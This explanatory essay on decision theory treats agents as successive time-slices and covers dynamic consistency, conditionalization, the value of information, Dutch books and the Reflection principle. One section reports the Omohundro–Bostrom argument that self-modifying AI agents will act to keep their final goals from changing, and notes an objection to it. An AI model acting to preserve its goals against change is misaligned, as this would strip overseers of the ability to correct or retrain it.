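# Agents as successive time-slices that disagree about expected value

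## What it means to treat an agent as a series of time-slices

Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, usually asks which act is best for an agent to choose at one moment. But real agents learn and forget over time, their tastes change, and they often have to carry out on one day what they decided on another. To study such agents, philosophers, economists and AI theorists often describe them as a series of *time-slices*. A time-slice is an agent as it is at one moment, with the beliefs, evidence and preferences it has then. A woman at breakfast is one time-slice, and the same woman at lunch is another. Using this description doesn't require a view on what a person ultimately is. The philosopher Hedden, for example, uses the term in *Time-Slice Rationality* without holding that people literally consist of temporal parts.

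On Monday, Nora considers hiring a sailing boat for Saturday, which would cost 40 euros. A dry day on the water is worth 100 euros to her and a wet one nothing. She thinks a dry Saturday is 70 per cent likely, so the boat seems worth hiring. On Tuesday she reads a forecast of rain, and it no longer does. In one sense, Monday's Nora and Tuesday's Nora disagree about whether to hire the boat. But it would be odd to call them opponents, because Monday's Nora would also have dropped the idea if she had seen the forecast.

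### The vocabulary

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. On Monday, for example, Nora's credence in a dry Saturday is 0.7. The *expected value* of an act is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by the agent's credences. On Monday, the expected value of hiring the boat is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 40, or 30 euros. By Tuesday evening, her credence in a dry day has fallen to 0.2, and the expected value to −20 euros.

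The fall to 0.2 follows a rule. *Conditionalization*, or ordinary updating, is the rule that, on learning E, the new credence in A equals the old credence in A given E. With P₀ for the credences before learning E and P₁ for those after,

P₁(A) = P₀(A | E) = P₀(A and E) / P₀(E).

On Monday, Nora gave credence 0.24 to a rain forecast followed by rain and 0.06 to a rain forecast followed by a dry day, so her total credence in a rain forecast was 0.30. When she read the rain forecast on Tuesday, she set every possibility without it to zero and scaled up the rest, which raised her credence in a dry Saturday given that forecast from 0.06 to 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2. Her Tuesday estimate is therefore the same as her Monday estimate conditional on a rain forecast.

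A *plan*, or policy, is a rule fixed in advance for what to do after each thing one might learn. "Hire the boat unless the forecast is for rain" is a plan. On Monday, Nora's credence that rain will not be forecast is 0.70, made up of 0.64 for no rain forecast and a dry Saturday and 0.06 for no rain forecast and a wet one. She can work out that the plan has an expected value of 0.64 × 100 − 0.70 × 40 = 36 euros, against 30 for hiring the boat whatever the forecast. No other plan open to her does better, and when rain is forecast on Tuesday, she is content to follow it. She has *dynamic consistency*, meaning that her later self wants to carry out the plan her earlier self judged best.

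A *commitment* is a step by an earlier self that removes or penalizes options of a later self. Nora would make one if she paid for the boat on Monday with no refund. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. For Nora, this is perhaps an enjoyable Saturday. The boat was only a means to that, so she can give it up on Tuesday without giving up anything she wants for its own sake.

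### Three things that "the selves disagree" can mean

Nora's case is a *difference of estimate*. Her time-slices assign different expected values to the same act only because they have different evidence. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency*, an entry by members of an online forum about reasoning, has a similar case. Someone thinks on Tuesday that smoking is worth the money, then learns on Wednesday that it causes lung cancer and changes their mind. The entry rightly lists this as an example of what is not dynamic inconsistency, since the change was in the person's belief about the consequences. If there were a way to smoke without the risk, the Wednesday self might well agree with the Tuesday self again.

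In a *conflict over the plan*, by contrast, the earlier and later selves want different acts in the same situation. In another example from the LessWrong Wiki, a man decides on Tuesday that even if he buys whisky on sale the next day and feels extremely tempted, he should not drink it before the weekend. On Wednesday he buys it, feels tempted and drinks it. Tuesday's plan covered exactly this case, including the temptation, so his Wednesday self is rejecting the plan rather than responding to something unforeseen.

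Being "in the same situation" requires the same occasion and the same evidence. A woman who does not want to swim on Tuesday but goes swimming on Wednesday has not contradicted her earlier self, since she may have been tired on Tuesday. And if the evidence could differ, Nora would count as conflicted. The economist Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, kept the evidence the same by leaving out uncertainty. He imagined a consumer who chooses the best way to spread his spending over the coming years, and asked whether the consumer would keep to this plan if all his expectations about his future desires and means came true. Strotz found that, in general, he would not.

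The earlier self may also have a *wish to bind*, a willingness to pay for a commitment that keeps the later self to the plan. Suppose the whisky is worth 50 euros to the Tuesday self if he drinks it at the weekend and 20 if he drinks it on Wednesday, and he gives credence 0.6 to giving in. A lock on the cupboard is then worth up to 0.6 × 30 = 18 euros to him. Nora would instead pay to stay free to change her plan, because her Tuesday self will know more than her Monday self and want the same thing. If she bound herself on Monday to hire the boat, she would exchange a plan worth 36 euros for one worth 30, so she would pay up to 6 euros extra for a booking she could cancel after seeing the forecast.

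Nora and the whisky buyer can look alike to an observer, since both drop something they had earlier thought best. To tell them apart, the observer has to know what the earlier self had planned for the situation that actually arose. Disagreement between time-slices is easier to infer when someone gives up money to restrict their own later choices. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve monthly instalments when he could have had it in nine and earned the interest, and he explained the popularity of Christmas Clubs, a savings scheme with poor returns, in the same way. His other example, saving through insurance policies, is weaker evidence because people also buy insurance for the protection.

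The absence of such payments is only weak evidence that a person has no conflict over the plan. He may have one and never notice it, in which case Strotz calls him a spendthrift. If he does notice, he may find no suitable device for binding himself, or may prefer to choose the best plan among those he expects to follow through. Binding oneself is also risky when tastes and opportunities are uncertain, and Strotz thought this was why people don't do it more. Real people often have both something still to learn, like Nora, and some temptation to fear, like the whisky buyer. The first is a reason to keep options open, and the second is a reason to limit them.

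Impatience, too, can easily be mistaken for conflict between time-slices. The economists Ericson and Laibson use "present-focused preferences" for a large class of models in which people give priority to what they experience now, and they note that such preferences need not lead to dynamic inconsistency or a desire for commitment. Someone who cares much more about this year than next may plan accordingly and keep to the plan every year.

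### Why three fields took up the picture

Philosophers came to time-slices by asking whether the requirements of rationality apply across time. Suppose Nora had woken on Tuesday with a credence of 0.2 in a dry Saturday, with no forecast or other news to explain it. Something seems to have gone wrong, but it is not obvious what. She may have broken a *diachronic norm*, a requirement on how attitudes at different times fit together. Conditionalization is the best-known candidate. Or her Tuesday credence may just not fit her Tuesday evidence, in which case she broke a *synchronic norm*, which concerns only a single time, and what she thought on Monday is irrelevant. Hedden holds that all the norms are synchronic, and that for purposes of rational evaluation, two time-slices of one person are related much as time-slices of two different people are.

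The same question comes up about action. If Tuesday's self no longer prefers what Monday's self planned, does the plan itself give her any reason to carry it out? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) reports that philosophers including Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen have argued that it can. On their view, adopting a plan can affect what it is rational to do later even when the plan changes none of the payoffs. A rational agent could then overcome some conflicts by resolve, without restricting her later options. The entry calls it "a big if" whether they are on the right track.

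Economists wanted to explain a more practical puzzle, self-control and the lack of it. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, traces this interest to nineteenth-century writers on saving such as John Rae and N. W. Senior, who treated the pain of waiting as a central fact. The interest faded as economists came to model a whole lifetime of choices with a single utility function, a formula that scores each possible course of consumption. In such a model, a person weighs a tradeoff at seventy exactly as she did at twenty. Strotz could not reconcile this with the people he saw around him, some of whom had trouble abstaining while others went out of their way to restrict their own later choices. So he let the function's weights change with the present date, and concluded that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals".

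Gul and Pesendorfer summarize the literature that followed as treating the agent as an independent decision-maker in every period and resolving conflicts between these selves as a game. This is a way of modelling behaviour, so it should be judged by how well it predicts. Shefrin doubts that it predicts best, because he reads the evidence as favouring a model in which two systems, one fast and automatic and the other slow and deliberate, conflict within a person at the same moment. If he is right, much of the apparent conflict between earlier and later selves occurs within a single self.

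Theorists of AI were the last to take up the subject, and they asked about machines that can rewrite their own software. Such a machine decides, in effect, what its later time-slices will be like. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) observed that an improvement to a system's algorithms benefits the system for its whole future, and that a mistake lasts just as long. A modification that subtly altered the system's goals might make it behave very badly from then on, judged by its current goals. One of his examples is a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion.

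### Goal preservation and reflective stability

*Goal preservation* is an agent's acting to keep its present final goals in its future selves. Rational agents will tend to do this, the argument goes, because an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if its future selves still have them. It therefore has a reason now to prevent those goals from changing.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) states the argument in nearly this form but limits it to final goals, since any intelligent agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. This limit separates differences of estimate from conflicts over the plan. If the book-loving agent learns that its cellar is damp and moves the collection upstairs, it has changed a subgoal, much as Nora did when she gave up the boat, and its earlier self would have approved. If it comes to want books burned, its later self wants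 the opposite of what its earlier self planned, even with the same shelves and the same information. The argument is that an agent that foresees this conflict will have something like a wish to bind its later self. Strotz's consumer does this by restricting his later self's options, whereas Omohundro's machine would do it by controlling what its later self wants.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions, where an agent would serve its present goals better by changing them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) raises a deeper objection to the argument for goal preservation. It argues that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, so the agent lacks the reason to keep its goals that the argument relies on.

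*Reflective stability* is a broader notion. An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to change how it decides or what it wants, even if it could. The entry *Reflective stability* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, defines the property relative to a particular aspect of the agent's thinking. An agent is stable in that aspect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or modify its own code, it builds only successors that think the same way in that aspect. For example, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is reflectively stable in its goal, because it tries to build only other agents with that goal.

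A satisficer, an agent that accepts any option whose expected value clears some threshold, will approve of a successor that is also a satisficer. But it may also approve of one that always takes the option with the highest expected value, since it may expect that successor's results to clear the threshold too. Stability requires an agent to be unwilling to change, so a satisficer may not be stable.

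Causal decision theory rates acts only by what they cause. According to another entry on the Alignment Forum, an agent that follows this theory and can modify itself will approve only successors that follow a different rule. A paperclip maximizer of this kind would therefore keep its goal but change how it makes decisions.

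## A patient awaiting a test result, and why ordinary updating creates no conflict

Nora's time-slices disagreed about the boat but still agreed on a plan. The same is true of any agent who keeps one goal and updates in the ordinary way, provided a few other conditions hold. A medical example with slightly more arithmetic helps show why.

On Monday, a patient has a credence of 0.4 that she has a certain illness. If going without treatment counts as 0, treatment is worth +10 to her if she is ill and −5 if she is healthy, since it has side effects. The expected value of treatment is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = +1, so she would accept it if she had to decide on Monday.

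But she can also have a blood test and decide on Tuesday, when the result arrives. The test is positive for 90 per cent of people with the illness and 20 per cent of people without it. These are Monday's credences in the four possible combinations:

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Negative | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

After a positive result, her credence in illness rises to 0.36 / 0.48 = 0.75, and the treatment is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 5 = 6.25. After a negative one, her credence falls to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, and the treatment is worth about −3.85.

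So Tuesday's self will reject Monday's estimate of +1 whatever the result. Monday's self foresees this but has no reason to revise the estimate, because +1 is already the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. As Zollman and Dorst (2024) explain in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, under standard Bayesian updating today's credence always equals the weighted average of tomorrow's possible credences. The patient can therefore be sure on Monday that her credence will change, but she cannot expect it to rise or fall on average.

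Four plans are open to her, and Monday's self values them as follows:

| Plan | Expected value on Monday |
|---|---|
| Treat whatever the result | 0.48 × 6.25 − 0.52 × 3.85 = 1 |
| Never treat | 0 |
| Treat only if positive | 0.48 × 6.25 = 3 |
| Treat only if negative | −0.52 × 3.85 = −2 |

The best plan is to have the treatment only if the result is positive. On Tuesday, a positive result gives the treatment an expected value of 6.25, compared with 0 for declining, so she has it. A negative result gives it an expected value of −3.85, so she declines. Either way she follows the plan she made on Monday, although she now disagrees with her Monday self about the treatment's expected value.

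Without the test, Monday's self can expect at most 1. With it, she can expect 3, so she would pay up to 2 for the test. The gain comes entirely from negative results, since after a positive one she has the treatment, as she would have without the test. After a negative one she declines it, which spares her a loss of 5 if she is healthy but means missing a gain of 10 if she is ill. On Monday's credences, the expected gain is 0.48 × 5 − 0.04 × 10 = 2. She therefore knows when she pays for the test that it may harm her.

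A test can also change her credence without having any value to her. Suppose it were positive for 60 per cent of ill patients and 50 per cent of healthy ones. The treatment would be worth about 1.67 after a positive result and 0.22 after a negative one. She would have the treatment in both cases, so Monday's self would gain nothing by learning the result.

### Why the later self follows the best plan

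The agreement over the plan doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose the worth of an agent's acts depends on which of the states H₁, H₂, … is true, and that she will learn exactly one of E₁, E₂, … before acting. Let P be her credences on Monday, u(a, H) the worth of act a in state H, and d(E) the act that plan d assigns to evidence E.

1. On Monday, the expected value of a plan is the sum, over every combination of state and evidence, of the credence in that combination times the worth of the act the plan assigns there:

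   V(d) = Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) × u(d(Eₖ), Hᵢ).

2. By the definition of conditional probability, P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) = P(Eₖ) × P(Hᵢ | Eₖ). So

   V(d) = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × [ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) × u(d(Eₖ), Hᵢ) ].

3. If Tuesday's self conditionalizes and has the same u, the expression in square brackets is exactly the expected value she will give to the act d(Eₖ) after learning Eₖ.

4. Each bracket contains only one of the plan's acts. Monday's self can therefore choose the act for each piece of evidence separately, and she makes the total as large as possible by making each bracket as large as possible. Multiplying a bracket by P(Eₖ), which is positive for anything she thinks she might learn, does not change which act is best.

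The best plan is therefore to take whichever act is best given the evidence that arrives. If two acts tie, Tuesday's self may take either, and Monday's self does not mind which. So Monday's self, like Nora, has nothing to gain from a commitment.

### The value of free information

The same reasoning gives a well-known theorem about whether to gather evidence before acting, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, recounts the puzzle behind it, which the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier. Suppose a racehorse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact plus many others about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, as some philosophers held, both figures are correct. The puzzle is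 why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second.

Good's answer was that a rational agent who can make a free observation before choosing will expect to do at least as well by making it. Choosing without looking amounts to following a plan that has the same act after every result. Someone who looks first can still follow any of those plans, and can follow others too, so her best plan cannot be worse. If f(a, k) is the sum of P(Hᵢ and Eₖ) × u(a, Hᵢ) over all the states, then

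Σₖ maxₐ f(a, k) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ f(a, k).

For the patient, treating contributes 3 in the positive cases and −2 in the negative ones. The left side picks the better act in each case, which gives 3 + 0 = 3. The right side picks one act for both, which gives 3 − 2 = 1. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximize its citizens' total income. It can choose one tax regime for the whole country or the best regime for each state, and choosing state by state gives a total at least as high. The two sides are equal only when one act is best after every result, as with the weak test.

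Good called evidence "free" only if gathering it took no money, time or other resources and caused no missed opportunities, so the theorem does not justify collecting evidence forever. The theorem also did not quite answer Ayer, who had asked about evidence one already has. Good replied that consulting one's own records is another observation, which usually takes little time or money.

Frank Ramsey had already proved a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s, which Skyrms describes in *The Value of Knowledge*. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage included a form of the theorem in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

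### From consistency back to updating

The argument so far shows that a patient who updates in the ordinary way is dynamically consistent. But a patient who carries out her plan for this particular treatment may have updated by some other rule. The treatment is worth having whenever her credence in illness is above one third, so if she overreacts to a positive result and moves to 0.95 instead of 0.75, she makes the same choice.

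But suppose the only drug available is harsher, worth +10 if she is ill and −40 if she is healthy, so that it is worth taking only if her credence in illness is above 0.8. Monday's self plans to refuse it even after a positive result, because at a credence of 0.75 its expected value would be 7.5 − 10 = −2.5. Tuesday's self takes it, because at her credence of 0.95 its expected value is 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. Whenever Tuesday's credence differs from the one conditionalization would give, the selves will conflict over some possible choice whose break-even point lies between the two credences.

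Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, state that agents who maximize expected utility at every point have dynamically consistent preferences if and only if they update by Bayes' rule (here, conditionalization). Dynamic consistency here means roughly that if two courses of action are the same up to today, and the agent will think the first at least as good tomorrow whatever she learns, she thinks it at least as good today. The overreacting patient violates this condition because on Monday she prefers "never take the harsh drug" to "take it if positive", but on Tuesday she will prefer the second plan if the result is positive and be indifferent if it is negative.

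*Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian* (Epstein and Le Breton, 1993) derives Bayesian updating from weaker assumptions. It keeps Savage's axioms for rational preference except the sure-thing principle, which it replaces with dynamic consistency. Under the sure-thing principle, a choice between two acts should not depend on what happens in states where both have the same outcome.

Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, also began without assuming expected utility. He considered how an agent behaves in decision trees, diagrams of successive choices and chance events that end in consequences. For every finite tree, he required that only the achievable consequences matter, whatever the tree's shape, and that at each point the agent treat what lies ahead as a decision problem in its own right. With some further assumptions, such as that small changes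 in the odds do not abruptly change what is acceptable, he concluded that the agent must maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule.

Hammond's later version, *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022), presents the requirement as avoiding mistakes that the agent could have foreseen. He borrows an example from Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for another $93.85 because the difference seems small, though he would never spend that much on a radio if he already had the car.

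Unlike the better-known argument that a bookmaker could exploit someone who does not conditionalize, these results do not depend on anyone suffering a sure loss. But an agent who sees nothing wrong with disagreeing with herself over time could accept all of these results. Hammond's requirement that only achievable consequences matter is also open to dispute, because it rules out an agent who thinks that the risks she ran on the way to a choice should affect what she does next.

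### What the harmony depends on

The proof used the same function u on Monday and Tuesday, so it assumes a *fixed goal*. Suppose that by Tuesday the patient dreads the side effects and assigns treatment a value of −40 rather than −5 if she is healthy. After a positive result, she would now value treatment at −2.5 and refuse it, although her Monday self had planned to accept it and neither self misjudged the evidence.

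Both selves must also reason from a *shared prior*, the credences held before the evidence comes in. If Tuesday's self read the result correctly but started from a credence of 0.05 in illness instead of 0.4, a positive result would raise it only to about 0.19, and she would refuse the treatment. Two doctors with different views of how common the illness is could disagree in the same way.

The proof also assumes that *the agent can foresee the evidence and does not forget it*. If the laboratory reports a different disease that Monday's self had never considered, Monday's plan doesn't cover that case, so Tuesday's self isn't rejecting it. Forgetting does cause a conflict. Suppose the treatment is on Wednesday, and by then the patient will have forgotten the result. Her credence will return to 0.4, and she will accept the treatment even if the test was negative, which Monday's self wanted to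 avoid. On Monday she would give up as much as 2 units of expected value for a notebook in which to record the result.

The later self also has to be able to tell which evidence she has received, and Ahmed and Salow argue that sometimes she cannot. They imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. Someone who glances at it can narrow the hand's position only to the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, her evidence leaves open 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If she does not look, she values each bet at 50 cents and buys neither. If she looks, she always becomes two-thirds confident of the wrong answer, buys that bet and loses 60 cents. She can work this out beforehand, so she should refuse a free look.

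This case depends on a disputed claim about perception. On another view, the glance makes her most confident of the central position, and looking may well be worthwhile. Ahmed and Salow think the dispute alone shows that Good's theorem is not a platitude. The patient's case does not depend on the disputed claim, at least if she can read the word "positive" and know that she has read it.

*Expected-utility preferences* matter because they let Monday's self add up the value of a plan result by result. For someone who gives special weight to certainty, what she prefers after a positive result may depend on what would have happened after a negative one. Expected utility also requires the agent to be able to compare any two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example from John Broome in which the agent can't. Abraham has to choose between obeying God and saving his son.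 Neither option seems better, and they aren't equally good either. He may reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, and he would have done better never to set out.

An agent's time-slices may be able to agree even if she does not maximize expected utility. Epstein and Schneider also study an agent who is unsure of the odds, holds a set of credence functions, and judges each act by the lowest expected utility that any of them gives it. She violates expected utility theory but is still dynamically consistent if she updates every function in the set by Bayes' rule and the set includes every combination of one function's credences about what she will learn next with other functions' credences about what would follow. This does not contradict Hammond, because Epstein and Schneider fix in advance the order in which the agent learns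 things, whereas Hammond's agent must be consistent in every decision tree.

Finally, the *world must not respond to the plan*. Suppose the clinic orders a better version of the drug only for patients it expects to take it whatever the test shows. The value of treatment after a positive result would then depend on what the patient would do after a negative one, so she could no longer choose the two parts of her plan separately. Making the observation must not change the relevant facts either. Skyrms illustrates this with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it, which uses it up.

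### Whether the earlier self must trust the later one

Monday's self never sees the test result. If someone told her only that Tuesday's self will want the treatment, she would not know whether the reason was a positive result or a sudden panic. So she may seem to be deferring to her later self, on grounds she cannot check, more than agreeing with her.

Monday's self has already worked out what each test result would justify, using her own credences. She only has to trust Tuesday's self to read the result, conditionalize on it and choose the best act. That is still a substantial assumption, and Good's proof needs it. Skyrms describes two agents for whom it fails, and who therefore have no reason to welcome free information. One is a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. The other is a compulsive loser who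 updates perfectly and then chooses the worst act available.

The same is true of the patient who overreacts, if she knows she overreacts and the harsh drug is the only treatment available. Without a test, she would refuse the drug, for a value of 0. With a test, she would take it after a positive result, which Monday's self values at 0.36 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = −1.2. She would therefore give up as much as 1.2 in expected value to avoid the test. *Non-Bayesian updating*, a paper in economic theory, models an agent of this kind, who breaks Bayes' rule, anticipates doing so, and plans accordingly.

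Trust matters more when the agent cannot list her possible evidence in advance. Perhaps the patient will spend an hour with a specialist and come away with a new credence, without being able to say on Monday what she would have to hear to reach it. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds if, on Monday,

P(A | tomorrow's credences are Q) = Q(A).

If she learned only that her credence in illness would be 0.75 after the visit, she would adopt 0.75 now. This condition expresses her belief that the visit will inform her and not merely change her mind.

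It isn't always reasonable to believe that about one's later self. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, gives the examples of expecting to forget something or to reason badly. Horowitz also discusses R. A. Briggs's proposed correction, which is to defer to one's later credence minus the error one expects in it. If the patient knows that she will go to 0.95 when conditionalization would take her to 0.75, she should adopt 0.75 on learning that her credence will be 0.95.

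Horowitz also argues that conditionalization is a good disposition but a bad plan, judging both by the accuracy of the resulting beliefs. A planner assesses a plan on the supposition that she will carry it out, which may give her information that her later self lacks. Suppose a friend will buy either a red salamander or a spotted one, whichever you believe the pet to be. If you learn only that it is a salamander, a credence of 0.5 in red seems right. Yet a plan to become certain that it is red would guarantee you a true belief. The argument does not affect the patient, because her illness does not depend on what she believes. But it shows why a proof about plans has to exclude cases where the plan affects the facts that the beliefs are about.

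Horowitz takes from Miriam Schoenfield a case in which the harmony between the patient's earlier and later selves is harder to maintain. A pilot calculates in the air that she has enough fuel to reach Paris, then notices that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to impair her judgment. Schoenfield suggests that the best plan to make may not be the best one to follow. On the ground, the pilot might do well to plan to suspend judgment about any calculation she makes at that height, because if she tried to weigh all her evidence there, she could easily get it wrong without noticing. In the air, the calculation may seem sound to her and she may want to fly on. Her two selves then conflict over the plan even though they have the same goal.

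## A bettor whose beliefs drift, and whether later beliefs must fit earlier ones

The patient who overreacted to her test result made a choice that her earlier self would have paid to prevent. According to a well-known argument, a bookmaker who knows how she updates can also make a certain profit from her, or from anyone who updates the same way. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that the bettor thinks fair but that together lose money whatever happens. It is diachronic if she makes the bets at different times.

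Suppose a bettor thinks on Monday that there is a 0.5 chance of rain before Tuesday's race. Her credence that a horse called Juno will win, given rain, is 0.6. If she conditionalized, she would therefore move to 0.6 on seeing rain, but she will in fact move to 0.5. A bookmaker who knows this offers her three trades:

1. On Monday, she pays 0.60 euros for a bet that returns 1 euro if it rains and Juno wins. If it doesn't rain, he gives her the 0.60 back.
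2. Also on Monday, she pays 0.05 for a ticket worth 0.10 if it rains.
3. On Tuesday, if it has rained, she sells him a bet on Juno. He pays her 0.50, and she owes him 1 euro if Juno wins.

| | Rain, Juno wins | Rain, Juno loses | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional bet | +0.40 | −0.60 | 0 |
| Ticket | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Tuesday's sale | −0.50 | +0.50 | no sale |
| Total | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

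Each trade is fair by the credences she has when she makes it. In general, if her credence in the evidence is d, her credence conditional on that evidence is n, and she will move to r after learning it, she loses d × (n − r) for each euro at stake. If r is higher than n, the bookmaker reverses all the trades. Paul Teller published the argument in 1973 and credited it to David Lewis.

On Monday's credences, the conditional bet and the ticket each have an expected value of zero. The loss comes from Tuesday's sale, in which she accepts 0.50 for something that Monday's self thinks is worth 0.60 if it rains. Monday's self gives rain a 0.5 chance, so she expects the sale to cost her 0.05, and the ticket only makes that loss the same whether or not it rains. She would therefore pay up to 0.05 to stop Tuesday's self from trading. The two selves already disagreed about the plan before the bookmaker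 found a way to profit from it.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher have objected that she might see the trap coming and refuse Monday's bets. But her Tuesday self would still sell a bet on Juno for 0.50, and by Monday's credences that sale would lose her 0.05 on average, so refusing Monday's bets would only make the loss uncertain.

The bookmaker needs to know how the bettor will update. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* explains that someone who picks new credences only after the evidence arrives is not open to a Dutch book, however she picks them. She is exposed if she follows a rule, fixed in advance, other than conditionalization. If her beliefs drifted without any pattern, the bookmaker would not know on Monday whether to sell her the conditional bet or buy it from her.

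### The reflection principle

The same trades work if the condition concerns the bettor's own future beliefs instead of the weather. Suppose that on Monday she thinks there is a 0.5 chance that her credence in Juno will be 0.5 on Tuesday, but her credence in Juno conditional on that is 0.6. If "my credence will be 0.5" replaces "it will rain" in the trades, she again loses 0.05 whatever happens.

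Bas van Fraassen used a book of this kind in 1984 to argue for the principle he called *Reflection*:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

P₀ is the agent's credences now, and P₁ is her credences later. Her credence in A now, conditional on her later believing A to degree r, should be r. Her present credence should therefore equal the weighted average of her possible later ones, as the patient's did before her test. Skyrms's condition for valuing information one cannot describe in advance is a version of the same principle.

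Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, no longer relies on bets. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50 per cent chance of rain at six in the evening and updates the forecast overnight. If the forecaster's own manual guarantees that the morning figure will be below 20 per cent whatever data come in, something is wrong with his procedures, even if nobody bets on them. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to have. This condition is weaker than the 1984 formula and also covers people whose credences are not precise numbers.

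The forecaster can rewrite his manual, but it is less clear that the argument applies to someone who expects her beliefs to change in a way she does not approve of and cannot prevent.

### When not to trust a later self

*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several cases of this kind. In one, from David Christensen, you are certain that you will take a drug that makes people 99 per cent confident they can fly by flapping their arms. By Reflection, you should be 99 per cent confident now that you can fly this way. In another, from William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti for dinner and know that you will later forget what you had. You will remember only that you eat spaghetti one night in ten, so your later credence that you ate it tonight will be 0.1, but this gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

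The later self may also trust someone too much. In an example from Maher, you are 90 per cent sure that a magician called Persi knows how a fair coin landed, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. Suppose you learn only that you will become certain of heads. Persi will be right if he knows, and half the time if he is guessing, so your credence in heads should now be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. Briggs's rule, which subtracts the expected error in the later credence (here 0.05), gives the same answer.

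Some apparent exceptions to Reflection are not real ones. Luc Bovens describes a small-town scientist who believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt theirs within three months, and with good reason. Briggs thinks the scientist should lower her credence now, rather than stand by her hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, provided she expects that evidence to be true and not misleading. Briggs's qualified principle requires Reflection only of an agent who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence.

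But if Reflection has exceptions and a bookmaker can exploit anyone who violates it, being exploitable cannot always be a sign of irrationality. This threatens the argument for conditionalization, which uses nearly the same bets. Briggs answers that some Dutch books reveal *incoherence* and others only *self-doubt*. Someone who believes both a claim and its negation is incoherent, but someone who only suspects that she believes both may have good evidence for her suspicion. Similarly, failing to conditionalize is incoherent, but violating Reflection only means suspecting that you will fail to conditionalize, which is sensible if somebody is about to drug you.

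Briggs tells the two kinds of book apart by holding fixed the bets the agent actually makes and asking whether they would also lose if her beliefs had been different. In the Reflection book, if her credence in Juno on Tuesday is not 0.5, she makes only Monday's two bets and loses 0.05. But the same two bets would have won her 0.45 if her credence had been 0.5 and Juno had won, so this book exposes only self-doubt.

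Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the bettor cannot be mistaken about her evidence. So if it stays dry in the original book, Briggs considers only situations without rain, and the bettor loses 0.05 in all of them. If it rains, the bettor makes all three trades and loses 0.05 in every situation with rain. This book exposes incoherence because she loses in both cases.

Without that assumption, the test on a dry day could include rainy situations, Monday's two bets would win 0.45 in some of them, and the two books would get the same result. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a different test, on which bets show incoherence only if they would lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The book for Reflection fails that test too, but whether any Dutch book for conditionalization passes it remains open.

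### Two selves and two spouses

Christensen had a more general objection, which Easwaran and Stern discuss at length in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. Suppose a husband's credence in rain is 25 per cent and his wife's is 50 per cent. A bookmaker offers the husband a bet that wins him 1 dollar if it stays dry and loses him 3 if it rains. He then offers the wife a bet that wins her 2 dollars if it rains and loses her 2 if it stays dry. Each bet is fair by the credence of the person who accepts it. But if it rains, the couple lose 3 dollars and win 2, and if it stays dry, they win 1 and lose 2, so they end up a dollar poorer either way.

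Christensen thinks it obvious that neither spouse has to be irrational, since two people can reasonably disagree about the weather. He argues that if a sure loss doesn't show a fault in the couple, it doesn't show one in a bettor whose Monday and Tuesday selves disagree either.

One reply is that an earlier and a later self have to cooperate in ways that two people need not. Briggs argues that inference and planning would be impossible without some coherence over time, so the selves in a well-run mental life will fit together better than two strangers do. Conditionalization still lets beliefs change as much as the evidence requires, but it rules out policies for changing them that make no sense from the agent's present point of view.

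The bettor also differs from the couple because on Monday she already has a rule for updating, whereas the husband has no rule that will turn his credence of 25 per cent into his wife's 50. We may therefore be able to criticize Monday's self alone, for planning to respond to rain in a way that her own conditional credences do not support. But this gives only a norm for plans. If she had planned on Monday to conditionalize and then failed to do so on Tuesday, Monday's self would have done nothing wrong, and Christensen could still ask why Tuesday's self should care about Monday's plan.

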